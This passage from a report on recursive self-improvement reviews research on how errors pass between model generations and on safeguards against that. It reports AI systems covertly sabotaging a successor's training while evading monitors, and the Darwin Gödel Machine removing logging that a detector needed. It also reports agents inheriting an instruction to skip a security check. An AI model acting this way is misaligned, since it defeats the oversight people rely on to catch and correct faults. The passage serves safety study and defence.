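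**Errors pass to successors** only if checks miss them and later versions keep or enlarge them. For example, a model might slightly prefer results that look good to results that are true, and then design its successor's tests to reward the same preference. If each generation had a 2% chance of acquiring a lasting error that everyone missed, the chance of at least one in 20 generations would be 33%. Recursion could be dangerous even without raising the risk per generation, because it could fit 20 generations into the time that people now take for one or two.

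The work on hidden traits shows one way an error could be passed on by accident, but sabotage could also be deliberate. Pu and colleagues describe RSI Control Arena, which tests whether an AI can covertly sabotage the training of a successor. Some attacks succeeded without hurting performance on the assigned task. Monitors caught more attacks when they could read the AI's reasoning, but still missed some. The tests don't measure how often a model would attempt sabotage.

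More capable systems might also get better at finding errors in their successors. A system that judges every change by its present goals, as a Gödel machine does, would have a reason to prevent those goals from drifting. But it would protect a mistaken goal just as well as a good one.

### The case that gradual loops are manageable

Existing loops have several features that make them easier for people to control. Most level off after a few rounds. Zhang and colleagues point out in their work on introspection that even the most sophisticated loops still depend on outside benchmarks and criteria that people designed. Each version also differs only a little from the last, so people should have time to notice a problem and stop the loop.

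Jiang and colleagues take several precautions when they update their customer-service model. They keep the failures it learns from separate from the cases that test it, freeze each test before use, compare the new version with a rival on real conversations, and require a person to approve the release. Two other ways of training on the same corrections failed badly. One collapsed during training, and the other produced a model that immediately handed customers to a human and passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases. The tests exposed these failures, which were obvious.

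That system's tests cover the quality of customer service, though, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues' loop was also gradual, yet its models lost their refusals while keeping their mathematical ability. A limit on how capable a loop can make a model doesn't limit how unsafe the model can become. A gradual loop is manageable if people keep measuring whatever might drift, which is a much stronger condition than being slow.

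### Safeguards and the evidence for them

A self-editing system needs an evaluator it can't alter. Pu and colleagues report a case in which the Darwin Gödel Machine removed the logging that a hidden detector needed, without fixing the behaviour the detector was meant to catch. They recommend keeping final approval, permissions and the power to restore old versions outside the system's control. They infer this from failures like that one and say it still needs testing.

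Retesting before keeping an edit has more direct support. Pu and colleagues describe ReSI, a method that generates several candidate updates and keeps the one with the largest safety gain, provided that it still follows instructions and helps with legitimate requests. ReSI compares each candidate's instruction-following and helpfulness with those of the *initial* model, which guards against a gradual loss of usefulness. A developer could compare refusals with the initial model's in the same way. The researchers tested ReSI on four models, for one to three rounds each.

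*SAHOO* (2026) measures how far a model's behaviour has drifted in each cycle and compares the result with thresholds based partly on human judgements. The experiments covered programming, truthfulness and school mathematics, so they don't show whether the method would detect a subtle change in goals. Full safety tests after every edit would also be expensive. A company could collect a week of edits and test them together, but the model would then learn more slowly.

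Restoring earlier weights is technically easy, especially with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged. It is harder to undo the other effects of a bad edit. In an experiment by Roesner and Kohno, which Pu and colleagues describe, poisoned test tasks led Hyperagents to add an instruction to skip a security check. Later versions inherited the instruction and kept it through further improvement on clean tasks, losing it only when the tasks penalised the flaw. Restoring a self-editing model would similarly require finding the notes, training data and successors that the faulty version had influenced. Another survey, which Pu and colleagues summarise, found little evidence about systems that resume learning after a repair.

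Developers can also limit what a model trains on. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) tested a filter that kept only the 20% of training examples with the smallest gradients, which would change the model least. This preserved safety best but lowered performance on the new task by 0.8 to 1.9 points. The drop could be larger for a model that trains on news. The facts it predicts worst tend to produce the largest gradients, so the filter might discard what the model most needs to learn.
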